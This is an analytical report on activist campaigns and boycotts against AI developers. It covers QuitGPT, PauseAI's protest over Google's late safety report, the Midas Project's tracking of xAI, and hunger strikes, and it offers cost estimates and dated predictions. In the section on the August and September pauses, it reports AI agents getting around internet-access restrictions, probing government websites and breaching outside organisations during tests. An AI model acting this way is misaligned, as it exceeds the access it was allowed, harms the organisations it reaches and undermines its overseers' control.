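OpenAI has no daily share price, so outsiders learn what investors think mainly when it raises money. It recently cut its target valuation from at least $1.4tn to $1.25tn because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes. Campaigns might have contributed to this 11% cut, but so might competition or the weaker market for technology shares.

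OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20bn and then go public. Anthropic has just received about $79.4bn, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors' opinion should therefore worry OpenAI's managers more than Anthropic's for now, although researchers cannot measure it from day to day.

### Size, promises and frameworks

King found that larger companies attract more coverage but don't clearly concede more. This may not apply to the listed developers, because no company was worth much more than $600bn in the years he studied.

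King also measured company size by number of employees, which works badly for AI developers. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Mowshowitz, and Alphabet has about 190,000. King's estimate would therefore give a boycott of Alphabet nearly three times the coverage of a boycott of Anthropic. That is hard to believe, given that Anthropic's stock-market debut was news around the world.

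Safety claims should matter more. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Given King and McDonnell's findings on prosocial claims and the experiments on hypocrisy, these statements make Anthropic an attractive target. Since its founding, OpenAI has also presented itself as working for the benefit of humanity.

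All five developers have published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks give activists specific promises to check, but the companies can rewrite them. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, in the newsletter itbb, recounts how Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in February 2026, the month it raised $30bn. SaferAI, which rates how developers manage risk, had already cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 for replacing measurable limits with vaguer ones, and cut it again to 1.7 a year later.

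Some developers also have committees that resemble the responsibility structures in McDonnell and colleagues' study. In 2024, OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay a release over safety concerns. Anthropic's trust is harder to classify, and Mowshowitz considers it a good governance body but not a safety body. McDonnell and colleagues' study relied on shareholder proposals, which a private company doesn't receive, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI.

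Reputation can also fall quickly, and King found that boycotts worked best after such a fall. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. This is plausible because few people know which company built which model. An incident at one developer may therefore make the other four easier to influence too.

### Customers, governments and staff

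A paying user can switch to another chatbot in a few minutes. Business customers can also move quickly. Vercel, which helps developers run software, said that open models (which anyone can download) handled more than half of its text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, according to Yeni Şafak. But nearly two-thirds of the spending on its platform still went to Anthropic, so customers seem to switch more readily for cheap, routine work.

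Leaving Google or Meta is harder. A person who objects to their AI models would have to give up search, email or the social network her friends use, or avoid only the AI features, which would cost the companies little. Few people see which chatbot someone uses, so a chatbot boycott can't spread by example as easily as a boycott of a car or beer brand.

Customers who boycott xAI's chatbot, Grok, may still send money to SpaceX, which makes most of its AI revenue by renting computers to developers such as Anthropic and Google. A customer who switches to Anthropic's Claude, for example, may help pay for computers that Anthropic rents from SpaceX.

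Large customers are a better route for activists. Businesses now provide most of OpenAI's revenue, up from 30% earlier, according to Ryan. Anthropic told investors that it expects to depend on a limited number of customers for the foreseeable future. Activists could press those customers, as the Rainforest Action Network pressed Home Depot over Boise Cascade's timber. But they would have to find customers that care more about the activists' opinion than about using the best available model.

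The government can punish developers too, though not always for conduct that activists oppose. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

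The politicians in McDonnell and Werner's study seemed to avoid boycotted companies, but the administration acted against a company for keeping a limit that many activists want. A developer that promises campaigners to stay out of certain military work now has to count lost government contracts as part of the cost of that concession.

Local governments may be more useful to campaigners, because developers need local permission to build data centres. Anthropic told investors that opposition to these sites had become more organised. Protesters near a proposed site are in much the same position as those who kept Walmart out of a town. They may win often, but the developer can usually build elsewhere, and cancelling a data centre doesn't change how the developer tests its models.

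Losing skilled staff would still hurt these companies more than losing any other group, though the shares staff hold give them reasons to stay. Anthropic earned more than $6.6m per employee over the past year. It is less clear how long the company will depend on skilled staff, since its own model already writes more than 80% of its code.

| Predictor | Where the developers stand | Prediction | How far to trust it |
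|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-market listing | Four listed under founders' control, OpenAI private | Investors add little pressure, except on OpenAI before its offering | Low, since the studies didn't single out founder-controlled companies |
| Size | Worth more than any company in the older samples | More campaigns and coverage, no better chance of a concession | Moderate |
| Sales trend | Rising, very fast at OpenAI and Anthropic | Managers hardly notice a boycott's effect | High while growth lasts |
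| Earlier coverage of the company | Very heavy | Protests barely move share prices | Moderate |
| Recent fall in reputation | Possible for all five after an incident at one | Campaigns do best in the months after an incident | Moderate, since it rests on 53 concessions at most |
| Safety claims | Many, especially at Anthropic and OpenAI | More campaigns that accuse them of broken promises | Moderate for being targeted, low for conceding |
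| Committees and frameworks | All five have a framework | Slightly more willing to talk | Low |
| Ease of switching | Easy for chatbots, hard for Google's and Meta's main services | Some customers leave, but few others follow | Moderate |
| Dependence on government | Important to all, and hostile to some of Anthropic's limits | Promises on military use cost more than other promises | Low, since it rests on one dispute |
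| Scarce staff | All five compete for them | Demands that staff support do better | Moderate |

### Two demands and the same amount of pressure

None of these predictors describes the demand itself, which largely determines the concession cost in the bargaining models. A developer's answer can be very different when a campaign asks it to publish a safety report on the day it releases a model than when a campaign asks it to halt a training run for three months.

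If a campaign cut one quarter's sales by 5%, a developer with revenue of $16.8bn a quarter, which is what Anthropic earned in the third quarter, would lose $840m. This is a high estimate of a campaign's effect, since 5% is close to the loss that Bartley and Child found at clothing and footwear brands, whose customers are mostly individuals. The calculation leaves out any gain from activists' praise, which is rarely worth much.

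A safety report costs little, because the company has to test its models anyway before deciding to release them. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A frank report does carry some legal risk, because it might end up as evidence in lawsuits like those Moran mentions, in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. If the total cost is, say, $20m, the company should agree at once to publish the report.

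Halting the run delays the next model while competitors keep improving theirs. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak, which suggests that customers move to better models quickly, though it doesn't show how many would leave for a competitor. If the company lost a quarter of its sales for three months, it would lose $4.2bn in revenue, and most of that would also be lost profit because much of its computing bill is fixed. The company should refuse to halt the run unless activists could cut its sales by about 25%, nearly as much as Bud Light lost.

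This estimate could be too high or too low. A developer short of computing capacity could use the chips freed by a halted run to serve more customers. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it uses its own models to speed up its research. If that is right, a three-month delay could grow into a longer one.

Most of the cost of halting comes from losing customers to rivals. If all the leading developers halted together, customers would have no newer model from them to switch to. Some would still move to open models, which trail the leading closed ones by only about four months, according to the research institute Epoch AI. If the company lost 3% of its sales as a result, or about $0.5bn, the same campaign that failed before would be enough to win the halt.

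| Demand | Concession cost | Harm from the campaign | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report on release day | $20m | $840m | Agree |
| Three-month halt, alone | $4.2bn | $840m | Refuse |
| Three-month halt, with all leading competitors | $0.5bn | $840m | Agree |

(The shares of sales lost are guesses. The order of the three costs is much more reliable than the amounts.)

Anthropic has made the same argument. According to Fudan University, it proposed in June that the leading developers agree on a way to slow down or pause, but warned that a company that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a Tech Trenches blog post, notes that Anthropic would pause only if its competitors verifiably did so too. The argument may well be correct, but a company that wanted to avoid a costly concession would also make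 it. A conditional promise requires nothing of the company until its competitors agree, and it lets the company tell campaigners that it shares their aim.

Outsiders can also check a promise to publish a report on release day much more easily than a promise to stop a training run. Anyone can see whether the report appeared, but training happens inside a data centre, so activists would depend on employees or inspectors to learn whether it had stopped. A group that can't tell whether a company has kept its promise has less reason to reward the company for making it.

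Competition can make even the safety report expensive. If a competitor has just released a strong model and the report isn't ready, waiting a week for it could cost about $320m at the same rate of loss. That is less than the campaign would cost in this example, but more than many real campaigns could cost a company.

The halt would cost some developers more than others. Google and Meta could rely on advertising revenue while their models fell behind, and SpaceX might lose less from stopping work on Grok than from a halt at Anthropic and Google, which rent its computers. But these companies are harder to hurt through boycotts of their AI products, so a lower cost doesn't necessarily make them more likely to agree.

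### Predictions

These predictions cover campaigns that begin between December 2026 and the end of 2028, unless another date is given. They use King's six-month definition of a concession. The probabilities are judgements, not the output of a model.

1. Campaigns that ask one developer for a report, outside testing or some other disclosure beyond what the law requires will win concessions at least twice as often as campaigns that ask one developer to halt training or withhold a model (85%).
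2. None of the five will halt the training of a leading model for three months or more to meet a campaign's demand while its main competitors carry on (90%). A halt that a company orders because its own model has caused an incident doesn't count.
3. Most public promises to halt, if there are any, will depend on competitors doing the same (85%).
4. No boycott will leave OpenAI or Anthropic with lower revenue in any quarter of 2027 than in the same quarter of 2026 (90%).
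5. Over the first 20 campaigns against the listed developers, the average abnormal return for the day of the announcement and the day after will not differ significantly from zero (85%). This is a weak test, because 20 campaigns are too few to detect a small fall.
6. Campaigns that begin within three months of a widely reported safety incident at any of the five will win concessions more often than the others (65%).
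7. When a developer breaks a promise to publish a safety report on release day, it will usually have released the model within two weeks of a major release by a competitor (60%).
8. OpenAI will agree to more of the campaigners' requests in the six months before its share offering than in the six months after it (55%).

The second prediction matters most to campaigners who want to slow AI development. If it fails, the most likely reason is pressure from staff. If several hundred researchers at one developer threatened to leave unless it stopped a training run, the company would face a delay whether or not it conceded, so it would gain very little by refusing.

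## What campaigns against AI developers have achieved

In September 2025 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $25m to MAGA Inc., a super PAC (a US political fund that can raise unlimited sums) that supports President Trump. The gift was nearly a quarter of what the fund raised in the second half of that year, according to Everything PR News' *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026). It provoked the best-known boycott of an AI developer so far.

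### QuitGPT

The boycott, QuitGPT, began in early 2026. Its organisers describe themselves as democracy activists, and some are anonymous. On their website, they asked people to leave ChatGPT and promised to end the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to stop all donations to Trump, Republicans and "their Big Tech SuperPAC". The last of these referred to Leading the Future, a fund that opposes strict AI regulation, to which the Brockmans had given another $25m. The organisers also objected that US immigration enforcement screened job applicants with a tool that ran on an OpenAI model.

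The organisers chose their target much as Baron and Diermeier would advise. They thought xAI was worse, but hardly anyone used Grok. ChatGPT's users were young and progressive, and many didn't know about the alternatives. The demand was stranger, because OpenAI could not grant it and could only put pressure on its president. The company says that it has never given to a super PAC and that its employees' donations are personal.

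QuitGPT grew most after a separate dispute over military use of AI. On 27 February, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract over the limits it had set on such use, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that QuitGPT's Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers after the news, according to the account's operator.

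### How many people quit

The organisers' totals rose quickly, but they did not always count the same thing.

| When (2026) | Organisers' figure | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | 17,000 | Sign-ups on the website |
| Mid-February | 700,000 | Described as pledges or supporters |
| 2 March | 1.5 million | People who had "taken action" |
| About 3 March | 2.5 million | People who had cancelled, pledged to stop or shared the news |
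| April | Over 4 million | Described as signatures on a petition |
| Later interview | 4.5 million | People who joined through social media or the petition |

The New Arab's *AI, ethics, and global conflict* (2026) describes the 700,000 as users who pledged to cancel subscriptions. But a footnote on the campaign's site says that its total includes anyone who shared the boycott on social media, and *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) notes the same about the 1.5 million, so both figures would include someone who reposted a message and kept using ChatGPT.

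Independent figures exist for one weekend. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports data from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks apps. US users deleted the ChatGPT app 295% more often on Saturday 28 February than on the day before, compared with a usual daily change of about 9%. The share of users who left may still have been small. If one user in 1,000 normally deleted the app each day, about four in 1,000 did so that Saturday. The organisers put the increase at almost 600%, about twice Sensor Tower's figure for that day.

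ChatGPT downloads moved less, falling 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday after rising 14% on Friday, Tech Digest reports. That left them about 6% below Thursday's level. Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the country. One-star reviews of ChatGPT, which take little effort to write, rose by 775%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by the whistleblower-support nonprofit Psst.org, the organisers estimate that they directly caused over 200,000 subscription cancellations and cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5bn. Psst.org did not verify either number. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions bring in $48m a year. The $1.5bn estimate is about 31 times that, so the organisers may have multiplied lost revenue by OpenAI's ratio of valuation to revenue. Even if the estimate is right, $1.5bn is about 0.1% of the $1.25tn valuation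 OpenAI recently sought.

OpenAI said in September that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million in March. If all 4.5 million of the boycott's supporters had quit, they would have been less than 0.4% of the September total. The boycott probably cost OpenAI very little in sales, though the company has published no cancellation data.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI tightened its terms on domestic surveillance within three days of the Pentagon announcement. The agreement it published on 28 February barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics pointed out that this did not cover data the government could buy, such as location records and browsing histories. On 2 March OpenAI added terms that rule out intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data (*Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026). The Pentagon also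 affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use the service.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman approached the Pentagon to rework the contract after a "widespread backlash". He told employees that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The two sides had not formally signed the new language when Axios reported it, and its use of the word "intentionally" leaves room for argument about incidental surveillance. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's shifting explanations that week raised more questions than they answered.

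The change in contract terms is the clearest concession to public pressure in any of these cases, but it is harder to credit to QuitGPT. The campaign had been asking for an end to donations, and its rally outside OpenAI's headquarters was on 3 March, a day after the change. Staff and civil-liberties critics were also objecting, and Altman spent the weekend answering questions on X. The deletions that weekend may have worried OpenAI's managers, but their effect can't be separated from that of the other reactions.

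The change also had no obvious downside for OpenAI. The Pentagon accepted it, and an official told Axios that the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. OpenAI kept the contract, so fairly little disruption would have been enough to win the change.

The organisers came closer to getting what they had asked for on donations, though not openly. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give it a second $25m in early 2026, but the money never came. In June, ten days after OpenAI published a post distancing itself from outside political groups, Brockman told staff on the company's messaging system that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". He also said he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the fund had become for them. The message became public on 30 September (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

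Several groups could claim credit. OpenAI employees had criticised the donation as an attempt to block regulation, and in July some of them pooled more than $200,000 for a rival fund, the Guardrails Alliance. The Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, credited progressives who had worked to make the fund Brockman donated to toxic, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. Brockman's words suggest that staff influenced him more than customers did.

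Under King's definition this is not a concession, because Brockman promised nothing in public. It also had little political effect. Leading the Future had $50m from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that in October it was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races.

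QuitGPT's most promising tactic may be petitioning universities to cancel their OpenAI contracts. At the University of Edinburgh, one supporter collected 500 signatures against a contract worth over $1m a year, about as much as 4,000 individual subscriptions. Students used the same approach to persuade universities to drop Russell Athletic. QuitGPT's organisers do not claim that any university has cancelled yet.

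### Google's late safety report

A campaign against Google in 2025 asked for much less. In March of that year, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, without a report on its safety tests. At a summit in Seoul the year before, it and other developers had promised to assess the risks of their most capable models and be open about how they did so. Google said the release was experimental. It published a short report about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April.

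PauseAI, a group that wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, campaigned over the delay. On 30 June about 60 people protested outside the London office of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and staged a mock trial. In late August 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to commit to a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to name the outside bodies that test its models. Time magazine covered the letter, but it received little further coverage.

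Google answered that it was meeting its commitments, which counts as a refusal under King's rule. But it published a safety report when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, which is most of what the letter's signatories had wanted in practice. Abito and colleagues' models allow for a company to change its conduct in this way without agreeing to anything.

European rules requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and document risks took effect that August, and California's governor signed the state's disclosure law in September. So Google's staff would have had to prepare much of this material anyway. The campaign may have helped, particularly on timing, but I would not give this case much weight without knowing what Google had already planned.

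### Broken promises at xAI

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, relies more on record-keeping than on protest. It publicly tracks which developers have done what they promised in Seoul. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and promised to finish it within three months. It missed the deadline in May. The Midas Project pointed this out, and the technology press reported it. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised.

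On 20 August xAI published a finished framework, about three months late, and a report on Grok 4, about six weeks late. The law is again another possible explanation, because xAI had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers at the end of July. Criticism from competitors' researchers may also have mattered more than criticism from a small nonprofit, since xAI and its competitors recruit from the same pool of people.

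Tracking a company's promises works best when they have dates, because anyone can see when the company misses one. Developers can respond by making vaguer promises, so tracking may discourage the commitments that are easiest to check. Tracking can also support a legal complaint. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own safety framework, and therefore California's new law, when it released a coding model. OpenAI denied the accusation.

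### Hunger strikes

On 2 September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He wanted the company to stop developing more powerful AI, and his strike lasted about 30 days. Three days after he began, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, started a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi stopped after about a week on medical grounds, while Denys Sheremet, who had joined him, lasted 16 days.

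Reporters covered the strikes because the tactic was unusual, and probably gave the three strikers more attention than a small march would have received. Neither company agreed to anything. Anthropic would have had to abandon its business to satisfy Reichstadter.

Trazzi asked for far less. He wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, to say publicly that it would stop developing frontier models if the other major developers did the same. In January 2026, within six months of the hunger strike, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country would join, and he said he thought so. His answer was close to the statement Trazzi had wanted, but he was giving his own opinion, not committing Google. The strike seems unlikely to have been the reason for his answer, because he had long favoured international coordination.

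### Campaigns since the summer of 2026

Protests followed within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack in July 2026. On 10 August police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour occupation, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). In September dozens of people marched through San Francisco from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's and on to city hall. They demanded a global treaty and a pause until stronger safeguards and international rules were in place, according to *Extincția este pe masă* ("extinction is on the table") from the Romanian news agency Mediafax. They also urged staff at both companies to quit, and the city to declare a local state of emergency over AI.

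On 9 September, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, called for a boycott of generative AI. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) fears catastrophes such as engineered pathogens or attacks on infrastructure, though he does not expect AI to wipe out humanity. He argues that companies have given unreliable systems too much access to the internet. He would lift the boycott once developers got their "house in order", and until then wants them to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that nobody can trust.

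By December there was little sign that the call had led to an organised boycott. Marcus named no single company, set no start date and had no organisation to enrol supporters, and King found that boycotts of several companies at once did worse. Marcus's later appearances were about other things. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that he pressed for regulation on Fox Business in October. Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’* reports that he argued on CNBC in November that OpenAI might become the next WeWork, the office-sharing company whose planned share offering collapsed.

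The autumn's narrowest demand came from Google's own staff. *Google staff push back on cutting off Search for schools* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 19 November that more than 540 employees had signed a union petition asking the company to stop cutting off Search for schools that turn off its AI tools. The research suggests that Google is more likely to concede because the request comes from employees and would not cost it much revenue. But the signatories are only about 0.3% of Alphabet's workforce, and several thousand people signed the Maven letter. King's six-month period ends in May 2027.

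### The pauses of August and September

Protesters who wanted AI developers to stop training appear, at first sight, to have succeeded twice. On 18 August, eight days after the students occupied its Washington office, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It had paused training of its most capable models again by 25 September, the same month as the San Francisco march.

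Security incidents explain both pauses better than campaigning does. The August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. The Press Trust of India attributed the September pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On either account, OpenAI was responding to its own models' behaviour. Anthropic also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, after its models had breached outside organisations during badly configured tests.

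The incidents also prompted the protests, so the protests and the pauses would have coincided even if neither had influenced the other. OpenAI didn't negotiate with the marchers or adopt their condition, which was international rules. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, once it was satisfied with its own safeguards.

Pressure could still have affected how long the pauses lasted or how openly the companies described them. Senators, regulators and employees were all watching by September, and a company that expects an investigation has good reason to look careful. But these were mostly public officials and insiders, not campaigners. The pauses do show that a developer will stop training for a few weeks, even if its competitors don't, when it fears its own model. The previous section's estimate that halting alone costs too much was for a three-month halt by a company that saw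 no danger in continuing.

### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of a model if its safeguards fell behind the model's capabilities. It dropped that promise in a new version of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy instead relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

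No campaign had won Anthropic's original promise to pause, so Anthropic did not take back a concession when it dropped the promise. Google's pledge not to build weapons was a concession, and it lasted nearly seven years, while Anthropic's promise lasted less than two and a half. Both companies dropped their commitments when keeping them had become expensive. The promise cost Anthropic almost nothing in 2023, when its models were far from any threshold and its revenue was small.

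The public hardly punished Anthropic for the change. Three days after the new policy took effect, the company lost its Pentagon contract for keeping a different promise, and customers rushed to download Claude. QuitGPT's site listed Claude among the alternatives to ChatGPT. The quarrel with the Pentagon was easier to follow than a revised policy document, which few people read. Campaigners who win a promise from a developer therefore need someone to keep checking its policies for changes, as the Midas Project does.

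### The cases against the predictions

These cases came before the predictions in the previous section, so their agreement with the predictions does not test them. The comparison still helps show which predictions have any support.

| Campaign | Main demand | Response | Strongest other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuitGPT, donations | Executives stop political giving | Second gift dropped, no public promise | Staff and political pressure |
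| Backlash over the Pentagon deal | Limits on surveillance | Contract terms tightened in days | Staff, critics, and a willing Pentagon |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt safety reports | Denial, then a report at the next major launch | New laws |
| xAI tracking | Publish promised documents | Published late | European code of practice |
| Hunger strikes | Stop, or stop if others do | No commitment | None needed |
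| March of September 2026 | Pause until there are international rules | OpenAI paused on its own terms | Security incidents |

Demands for disclosure or contract terms did better than demands to halt, which fits the first prediction. No developer halted training at a campaign's request while competitors carried on, and Hassabis's remark about a pause was conditional on everyone else joining. Both fit the second and third predictions. QuitGPT had the most supporters but no visible effect on OpenAI's growth.

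The sixth prediction, that campaigns do best soon after a safety incident, has been less accurate so far. The occupation, the march and Marcus's call all came within three months of the Hugging Face disclosure, and none has won a public promise. Their demands were also among the most expensive, which may be why they haven't won one. The seventh prediction, about late safety reports and competitors' releases, looks too easy to satisfy. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro a day after the Chinese developer DeepSeek updated its main model, but developers release models so often that most launches fall within two weeks of another developer's.

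There are too few cases to settle any of this. Among the campaigns for a halt, only the two hunger strikes have run for King's full six months. If half of all such campaigns succeeded, two failures in a row would still happen a quarter of the time. The cases also aren't independent, since the same few companies, laws and incidents recur in nearly all of them. The table includes only campaigns that reached the news, so it omits any quiet concessions.
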